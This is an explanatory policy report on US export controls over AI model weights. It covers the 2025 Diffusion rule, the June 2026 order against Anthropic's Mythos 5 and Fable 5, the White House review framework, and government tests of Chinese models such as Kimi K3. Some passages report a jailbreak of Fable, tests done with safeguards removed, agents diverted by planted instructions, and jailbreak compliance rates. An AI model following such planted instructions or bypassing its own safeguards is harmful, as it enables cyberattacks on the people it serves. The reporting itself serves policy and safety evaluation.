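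The clause has survived two changes of administration. BIS wrote it during President Trump's first term and extended it in 2024, under President Biden, to some new categories on the control list. In September 2025, BIS repealed most of the 2024 firearms rule to help American gun exporters, but *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025) kept the new categories and did not change section 734.7(c). The clause was still in the eCFR in August 2026.

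### Did the controls work?

The controls did not remove the original files from the internet. *The Right to Share Arms?*, a law journal article about the Fifth Circuit case, points out that the Liberator files remained freely available after their brief time on Defense Distributed's website.

The controls changed how Defense Distributed publishes its files. The group put them back on its website in 2020, while the State Department still controlled them, and continues to offer them. But it now screens visitors and refuses anyone outside the United States. People abroad can no longer get the files directly from the best-known publisher, but they can look for copies elsewhere.

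There appears to be no public record of a penalty for posting a gun file in breach of section 734.7(c), and the 2013 letter led to no reported charges. Publishers may be obeying the clause, or BIS may rarely enforce it. People who repost files anonymously or from abroad would be hard to punish. There is also no good measure of whether the controls have reduced gun printing in other countries, which was their purpose.

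### New Jersey's law and the Third Circuit

Export law does little to stop Americans from sharing gun files with one another, so New Jersey passed its own law in November 2018. The law makes it a crime to give someone in the state a digital file that can program a 3D printer to make a firearm, unless that person is a licensed gun manufacturer. It also covers files for magazines and other components, which section 734.7(c) does not.

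Defense Distributed challenged the law and lost in the Third Circuit in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Cheryl Krause held that the First Amendment covers computer code only when someone uses it to communicate ideas, so purely functional code gets no protection. To decide whether code is covered, courts have to consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code conveys.

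This view is narrower than the Sixth Circuit's in Junger's encryption case, where the court compared source code to a musical score. Krause rejected the comparison because people always use music to express something, while some code only makes a machine perform a task. But the Third Circuit did not decide whether gun files are speech. Defense Distributed had not explained in its complaint what its files did or what ideas they expressed, and it had turned down a chance to add those details.

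Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to take the case, arguing in its *Petition and Appendix* (2026) that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the justices asked for a response. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), and the petition was still pending in early December.

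### What a clause for weights would have to define

To control published weights, BIS would need both a paragraph like the one for guns and a rule requiring a licence for the weights. Entries on the Commerce Control List set the licence requirement for gun files. For weights, BIS could write an entry or send is-informed letters to particular developers.

The harder task would be deciding which models to cover. BIS could set a limit on training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. Developers can estimate this in advance, so they would know before training whether they needed a licence. But compute is an indirect measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers can produce an equally capable model with less compute, and distillation lets them transfer some of a large model's abilities to a smaller one. BIS would have to keep lowering the limit or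 let developers release increasingly capable models without a licence.

A limit based on capability, such as a score on standard tests, would account for better training methods. But a high score in mathematics or programming does not show how much a model would help someone do harm. The tests would also need replacing as models improved.

BIS could instead test for a particular hazard, such as how much a model helps a person with modest skills break into computers or make a pathogen. Testers would have to remove the model's safeguards first, since anyone who downloaded it could do the same. This approach would be closest to the gun clause, which covers files based on what people can make with them. But developers would not know the result until they had trained the model, and two competent teams might disagree about the result.

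That uncertainty matters when a violation can lead to prison. Defense Distributed argued that New Jersey's law was too vague because it covered files that "may be used" to print a gun. Krause disagreed, partly because whether a file can program a printer to make one is a question of fact. How much a model helps someone make a pathogen is a matter of degree, so BIS would have to specify the test and the result that triggers the licence requirement. One workable design would use training compute to decide which models to test for hazards, and the test results to decide which ones need a licence.

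BIS would also need an equivalent of "ready for insertion". People post compressed copies of models, as well as adapters, which are small files that modify a model the user already has. A developer could publish nearly all of a model's weights and leave someone else to post the rest. To prevent this, BIS could cover any set of files that a user can turn into a working model with little effort, as it does for gun designs.

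Altered versions are a problem more often with models than with gun files, because users fine-tune open-weight models and post the results, sometimes in large numbers. BIS would have to decide when an altered version is different enough to count as a new model, and who is responsible if someone fine-tunes a permitted model until it exceeds the hazard limit. If BIS also applied the clause to older releases, as it did with guns, everyone in the United States hosting a copy of a covered model would have to get a licence or take it down. A clause limited to new releases would be easier to enforce and would lose little control, since the older models are already in circulation.

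Finally, BIS would have to decide how to treat applications. If it routinely denied them, as it does for gun files, it would stop law-abiding companies from openly releasing covered models. If it instead approved a release once software companies had fixed the flaws that the model could exploit, the clause would only delay the release.

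## The 2025 US rule that controlled closed weights and exempted open ones

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already written one licence requirement for model weights. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, it issued a rule that limited exports of advanced AI chips worldwide and put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the Commerce Control List. BIS deliberately left out open-weight models. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later, before exporters had to comply, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

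### Which weights needed a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created control number 4E091 for the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Parameters meant any values the model learned in training. Operations meant the calculations in the main training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those in collecting and preparing the data.

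The rule's technical notes explain the count with a very simple network. Each training example takes two operations per parameter when the model produces an output and four more when the training program calculates how to correct the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D examples therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That works out to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

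BIS based the threshold on training compute because it considered compute a reasonable proxy for performance, and it said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts expected the next generation, above the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS had used the same number in September 2024, when it proposed that developers report their largest models to the government. According to the think tank CEPA, public data at the time suggested that no commercially available model had reached it.

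The rule also made it harder for developers to stay below the threshold through distillation. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. So a small model trained mostly on the outputs of a controlled model would usually have been controlled as well.

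### Who could receive them

The rule required a licence to export controlled weights to any country, but it let companies from the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, receive them without one if the facility storing them met its security standards. Under this exception, companies could store the weights in most countries, but not in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

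Companies with headquarters anywhere else needed a licence, and BIS would presume that it should refuse. This group included companies from China and Russia but also from India, Poland and Switzerland. (One passage in the rule's introduction says BIS would presume denial for every application, but the regulation itself limits this to recipients based outside the listed countries.)

The rule restricted foreign staff less than the order BIS sent to Anthropic in 2026. Regular employees of any nationality could work with controlled weights if their company was based in the United States or a listed country. The rule also put no new limits on hosted access, so customers abroad could still use the most advanced models through an app or API.

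Weights trained abroad could also fall under the rule. BIS argued that nobody could train a model above the threshold without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. It therefore claimed authority over any closed model trained abroad with more than 10²⁶ operations on chips subject to the EAR, including chips that Nvidia designs in California and has made in Taiwan. If a French company had trained such a model on Nvidia chips in Sweden, it would have needed an American licence to give the weights to an Indian company. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on other chips would not have removed this requirement.

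BIS would have struggled to check what foreign developers did with files on their own computers. It had more influence over American cloud companies, and warned them that they might be aiding a violation if they trained a controlled model for a customer whose parent company was outside the listed countries.

### What the rule exempted

A note to 4E091 excludes weights that have been "published" under section 734.7, which exempts material freely available to the public. The introduction to the rule also says that developers could publish open-weight models without a licence, so BIS was not trying to control the upload.

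The exemption also covered closed models that a developer made by training a published model further, if the additional training used no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of a moving threshold, whichever was higher.

That moving threshold came from a second note, which also exempted many closed models. BIS described the note as exempting closed models less powerful than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal weaker weights when they could download stronger ones. The regulation, however, measured power by training operations. A closed model was exempt if its developer had used fewer operations than someone would need, with the most efficient published methods, to match the best open model on a combination of widely used benchmarks.

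Suppose no open model is good enough to affect the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and three companies have closed models above it. A fourth company then publishes the weights of a stronger model, which would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match with the best published methods.

| Closed model | Training operations | Before the open release | After the open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Exempt |
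| B | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Exempt |
| C | 6 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Controlled |

The owners of A and B could now send their weights to most foreign companies without a licence, although the EAR's separate restrictions on particular recipients and uses would still apply. The limit on further training of open models would also rise from 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Better training methods could not reverse these changes. If researchers later matched the open model with only 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would stay at 3 × 10²⁶, because BIS wanted exporters to be able to rely on it.

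The rule applied regardless of who published the open model, so a Chinese laboratory could have loosened the American control on every closed developer by releasing one strong open model, without BIS's approval.

Because the rule measured models by the number of operations used to train them, it could also have exempted closed models that were better than any open model. BIS noted that closed developers had private methods that gave them more capability from the same amount of compute. If the owner of model B had used such methods, B might have outperformed the new open model and still been exempt.

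Companies could ask BIS to classify a model or decide for themselves whether it qualified, using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, joked that comparing a closed model with an open one in this way might give companies nightmares.

### Why BIS left open models out

BIS was following a position the Commerce Department had already taken. In July 2024 another of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) assessed the marginal risk of open weights, which is the risk they add to what already exists without them. If people can already get the same help from another model or a search engine,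 one more open model adds little danger.

NTIA warned that restrictions could slow research on AI safety and drive investment and skilled people to countries with looser rules. The United States and its allies would then have less control over how particular models spread. Narrow restrictions might do less harm, but ones based on specific benchmarks could miss important risks.

Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA as saying that measuring marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even if one could predict perfectly what models would do. The agency therefore recommended that the government collect evidence on open models, including how far they were behind closed ones, compare it with set thresholds, and act if the risks became serious enough. CEPA notes that NTIA also wanted the government to keep the ability to restrict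 open weights in case hostile countries exploited them.

Six months later, BIS cited the NTIA report and gave similar reasons. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now". With published weights, small research groups could study a model's safety and develop defences against cyberattacks, and governments could test the model for dangers. Small companies could build products that the large laboratories lacked the expertise to make, and BIS pointed out that they had used open-weight models to develop many of the leading translation apps.

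Politics may also have contributed to the exemption. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* links it to the backlash against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that covered open models and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Google and Microsoft had also argued against restricting open models, according to CEPA, and Meta said the United States would lose the chance to set global standards if it imposed controls.

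### Guarding weights that a developer could give away

The exemption was hard to reconcile with BIS's reasons for controlling closed weights. BIS had warned that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights might permanently have the model's full capabilities, and that after even one leak it would be difficult to stop the weights from spreading. Both dangers are greater when anyone can download the weights. Yet a developer with a model above the threshold could post the weights online without a licence, even though it needed one to send them to a single company in India.

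BIS exempted open weights because the models that companies were publishing were weaker than the best closed ones, and it considered their risks smaller than the benefits of openness. A ban would have taken those benefits away from researchers and small businesses.

That judgement was reasonable in January 2025, but it depended on open models staying well behind closed ones and on who might misuse them. Just Security points out that a country like China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller groups may rely more on open ones. An open release would therefore help users like the terrorists in BIS's example most.

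BIS promised to keep monitoring open models, as NTIA had advised, but the rule set no capability level above which publishing one would require a licence. The rule protected the lead closed models had over open ones, and its only automatic response to a stronger open model was to exempt more closed ones. This made sense, since guarding a closed model does little good when an equally capable one is free. But it meant that even a dangerous open release would have loosened the controls on closed models.

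### The withdrawal and what followed

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Trump administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed diplomatic relations. These complaints were probably more about the rule's limits on chip sales to most of the world than about its control on weights, which affected few models.

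BIS said it would publish a formal notice of the rescission and later a replacement rule, but the law firm Baker McKenzie noted that BIS gave no timetable or details for the replacement. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes the guidance BIS issued the same day, which covered chips, including those used to train AI models, but added no new control on weights to replace 4E091.

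The rule's formal status is less clear than its status in practice. In July 2026, the Federal Register's online record for the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025) linked to an agenda item called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", but did not show that BIS had completed the rescission. The entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as "now defunct".

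The best-documented control BIS has put on weights since then is its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which covered named closed models. BIS used an is-informed letter, which suggests that it no longer treated 4E091 as a working control. The White House's voluntary review is not an export control and exempts open-weight models, although Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* in August that officials were considering adding them.

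To restrict open releases through a general rule, BIS could reuse much of 4E091, including its way of counting operations and its provision on distillation. It would have to remove the note exempting published weights and narrow section 734.7, as it did for gun files. It would also need a new threshold, because the old one was meant to rise with each stronger open model.

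## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and the review that followed

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off access to leading AI models for the first time. The order covered two closed Anthropic models. Claude Mythos 5 had strong hacking abilities, and Claude Fable 5 was a weaker version for the general public that Anthropic had blocked from doing cybersecurity tasks.

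### What the letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Its main demand was that Anthropic get an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

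Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald (2026). The letter gave no technical details. Officials had learned of a jailbreak, which is a way to make a model do something its safeguards should prevent. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the information came from an Amazon researcher, through the company's chief executive. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

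The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it could turn Fable into a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the model found a few minor ones that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

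If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order achieved little, because a foreign spy could get the same help from a competitor's model. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic earlier in the year, which added to suspicions that officials were punishing the company.

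But Anthropic could not promise that Fable's safeguards would hold. Testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually. It tried to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop, and it monitored customers so that it could shut down attacks quickly.

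Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so an order that applied to foreigners also cut off Americans. The company called the order disproportionate but complied.

### How access returned

Some accounts put the length of the restrictions at two weeks and others at 18 days, because the government lifted them in two stages. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) describes both.

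On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick sent a second letter that partly restored access to Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the listed organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick could change the list at any time. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that the letter did not mention Fable 5, so the public still had neither model.

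On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to the letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence for any export or deemed export of either model.

According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards and promised to work with the government on standards for releases. But after the second letter, Axios reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the shutdown made anyone safer.

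The order showed how quickly a government can stop hosted access. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, as with goods inspectors can track by serial number. In this case, Anthropic's control over its own service was enough of a chokepoint.

### Is hosted access an export?

Lutnick's letter cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. It also cited the ECRA provision for interim controls on emerging technology.

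Both were a strange fit for an order covering every foreigner. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some grounds to worry about military intelligence, but the firm knew of no precedent for using a rule about countries such as China and Russia to require a licence for everyone else. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce normally uses is-informed letters to stop exports to specific buyers, often before it issues a public rule.

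In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties also questioned whether Commerce had followed the act's steps for identifying an emerging technology, which include consulting other agencies and notifying the public. They asked whether any open-weight models with the same capability were still in unrestricted use. If so, a foreign intelligence service could run one on its own machines instead.

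The main legal dispute was whether hosted access is an export. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that it probably is not, because a company releases technology only by revealing the technology itself. In a 2016 rule, BIS said "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and potential access is not one either.

BIS had also taken this view of cloud software for years. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. All three were still on the BIS website at the end of June. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS did not yet have power over remote use.

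Commerce could answer that access gradually transfers the model's abilities, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and others of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to extracting source code from object code. An engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, but the EAR does not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. If the chance of slow, difficult extraction does not make sharing object code a release of the source code, it is hard to see why distillation should make hosted access a release of the model. The comparison helps Anthropic less with customers abroad, because sending controlled object code out of the country can still require a licence.

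Rozenshtein suggests a different argument for the government, based on the model's answers. The EAR defines technology as information necessary to develop or use certain items, which can include software for cyberattacks. An answer that explains how to build such software might therefore itself be an export. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the letter did not make this argument, since it restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. The argument would also support a narrower order, requiring Anthropic to block dangerous answers to foreigners. To justify cutting off all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, and the two sides disagreed about that.

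The export lawyer Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out a broader case for the government. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a leading AI model has the kind of civilian and military uses that the controls were meant to cover. That is a good reason to control the model, but it does not show that someone who uses the model remotely has received it.

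The order had a stronger legal basis where it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, because some of them handle the weights. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad, and that the ban locked most engineers out of their own models. They probably overstate the lockout, because the order did not cover foreign-born staff who had become citizens or permanent residents.

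No court had ruled on these questions by the time the controls ended. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to block. The withdrawal letter, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), refers to BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Lutnick was saying that the risk had changed and did not concede that Commerce lacked the authority, so officials could try the same argument again.

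### From executive order to unpublished framework

The voluntary review began with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the letter. The text in the Federal Register opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the signed order with a May draft that gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30.

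The order gave agencies 60 days to produce a classified set of tests and a voluntary framework. The tests would be used to identify models with cyber capabilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". The framework would give the government and selected partners early access to those models. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security led the work on the tests.

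OpenAI went through a version of the review before the framework existed. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. The company said such reviews were not sustainable. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites an Axios report that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the limited one. OpenAI had limited its release without a legal order.

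Officials showed the finished framework to the industry at a meeting on 4 August. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* ("White House calls AI giants to a closed-door meeting: is the US framework for AI models settled?") (高, 2026) reports that more than ten companies sent representatives, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The White House did not publish the framework.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that meeting. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, a developer must store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs of who uses it. Officials asked companies to submit models close to their final form. Several parts of the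 government are involved in the review, and no single office is responsible for it.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that, under the framework's exemption for open-weight models, nothing in the text should be read as restricting them "once they've been released". That wording does not rule out government action before a release, when it would be most useful.

The White House defended the secrecy on national security grounds and said the framework was still evolving. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that the tests might need to be classified but said there was "no good reason to hide how the program works" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request for a copy of the framework. Stan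 (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by early September a coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to publish it, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still secret. A month later, Conner wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had seen it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

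### Why critics call it licensing

Critics say that developers need the government's approval in practice, despite the clause in the executive order disclaiming mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where Conner works, calls the system "voluntary" in name only and argues that the White House now decides what standards a new model has to meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it.

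This argument rests largely on the order of events. According to the administration, Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw Fable, and then received an order with criminal penalties. Two weeks later, OpenAI received a request and complied. Nobody can prove that OpenAI complied because of the order against Anthropic, but OpenAI's lawyers would have known that Commerce could send them the same letter. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the result was a system of "soft compliance", in which companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model is a security risk.

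The system is weaker than ordinary licensing because a developer that releases a model without review does not appear to break any law. It is also harder for companies to deal with. Under a normal licensing scheme, applicants know what they have to show, how long a decision will take and how to appeal. The voluntary review has a 30-day limit but no published test or right of appeal, and the government could still send an export-control letter afterwards. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said in a post quoted by TechCentral.ie that a framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies.

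Secrecy also makes favouritism easier. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that approves one company's model while holding back a competitor's because the President's family has invested in the first company. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic took a similar position in its statement on the June order, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

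### Should the review cover open-weight models?

Official policy supported open-weight models before the framework exempted them. The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* says these models help start-ups avoid depending on one supplier, let businesses and governments use AI on data they cannot send elsewhere, and are essential for academic research. The plan also says the leading open models should be American.

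Competition with China is probably the main reason for the exemption. A Just Security article on AI and American technological power argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a leading model, so they will adapt an open one. If the United States shut down its own open-weight development, those users would turn to Chinese models, and China's progress would probably not slow. The June order had already given Chinese laboratories a selling point, because it prompted some customers to look for models that Washington could not switch off.

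Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have campaigned together against early restrictions, saying that open models improve cybersecurity and prevent a few closed companies from dominating the market. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* also argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

These are good arguments against a ban but weaker ones against a review. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that banning open models would be "a terrible idea", but argues that their developers should have the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else, because ordinary use of open models also creates foreseeable risks. A review before release also matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights afterwards.

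Leaving open models out of the framework may not help the companies that make them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that some of these companies are unsure whether they could submit a model. Some people in the industry fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Fortune also notes that the exemption leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. But including open models would not change that much, because Chinese laboratories have little reason to volunteer for an American review.

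American open-weight developers have one good reason to stay out of the review. When the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the company could still serve a small group of partners and open access later. An open-weight developer that agreed to the same request could not publish its model until officials lifted the limits, and it would not know when that would happen. A review with a fixed end date that officials could not extend would give them and software companies time to prepare without the risk of an open-ended delay. The GPT-5.6 case suggests that an informal system might not keep to such a deadline.

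### The same letter and an open-weight release

Suppose Commerce sent a letter like the one Anthropic received to an American developer that had announced an open-weight model but not yet uploaded it. Most of the dispute over hosted access would not arise, because releasing the model would send the weights themselves abroad.

The government would also find it easier to argue that military intelligence services might get an open-weight model, because a developer that posts weights on a public website cannot keep anyone from downloading them. Anthropic could at least monitor its customers and close suspicious accounts.

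Commerce would still have to explain why the weights count as controlled technology. Mayer Brown points out that the EAR defines technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and that the letter to Anthropic did not name such an item. BIS could avoid part of this problem by adding the models to its control list. The firm suggests category 0Y521, a holding category that BIS could use for models of concern once it had worked out their technical features. Unlike a letter, an entry there would be public, so other developers could see which models were likely to need a licence.

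The larger obstacle is the exclusion for published items. Section 744.22(b) applies only to items subject to the EAR, and published weights ordinarily are not. This exclusion would be an open-weight developer's main defence. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it a "plausible out" even for Anthropic, but it seems a weak defence for a company that sold access to its models and kept the weights private.

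Commerce could write the letter to specifically require a licence for the upload. That would make the developer's duty clearer, but a letter to one company probably can't override an exclusion in the regulations, and a determined developer might win that argument in court. Anthropic complied at once with an order with a weaker legal basis, which suggests that most companies would not take the risk.

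If the developer did comply, the two sides would have fewer ways to settle. Lutnick first let Anthropic give access to a list of trusted partners, then lifted the controls after the company agreed to more safeguards. An open-weight developer could also give the weights to selected partners, but then the model would not be open. Extra safeguards would not reassure officials for long, because users can remove them. The remaining option is to delay the release while software companies fix the flaws the model could find.

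An order like this can stop an open-weight release only if officials send it before the upload. Officials learned about the jailbreak after Anthropic had launched Fable, and the order still worked because Anthropic could switch the model off. If Fable had been an open-weight model, the order could have made Anthropic take down its own download page, but it would not have recalled copies people had already downloaded. Officials would have had to learn of the danger earlier, from the company, a rival or their own tests, and the August framework gives them no regular way to test open-weight models.

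## Kimi K3 and US measures against Chinese open-weight models

The US government could stop Anthropic with a letter because Anthropic is an American company whose executives it can prosecute. It had no such power over Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and put the weights online on 27 July. After that, US officials could act only on Moonshot's suppliers and customers, and on Americans who might host or use the model. They debated how to do this for much of the summer, but by early December they appeared to have adopted no measure against K3 itself.

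### How capable K3 was

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, so few people could run the model on their own machines. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's technical description, lists 896 "experts", or sub-networks. The model uses only 16 of them, plus two shared ones, for each token, which keeps down the cost of an answer. CEPA put K3's price at half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within days, demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company stopped taking new subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

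K3 scored near the top of several public benchmarks, and Fortune (2026) called it a Mythos-level model that had arrived months ahead of schedule. But the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested K3 and found that it was much further behind in hacking, the Mythos ability that had worried officials. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

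ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that had been the best open-weight model at such work in June. But K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

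The testers also told K3 to attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, a job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the testers concluded only that K3 could attack small, poorly protected systems once someone had given it a way in.

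These scores probably overstate the American lead in what an ordinary attacker could use. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities, but customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards. The estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is also rough, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the testers to a few tests.

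### CAISI's tests of other Chinese models

CAISI had been testing Chinese models since 2025. That September, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The differences in security were larger. CAISI tested whether planted malicious instructions could divert agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

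In December 2025 CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. Its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of a set of Communist Party talking points when it was questioned in Chinese, and with 7 per cent in English. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found that it was about eight months behind the best American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, 2026).

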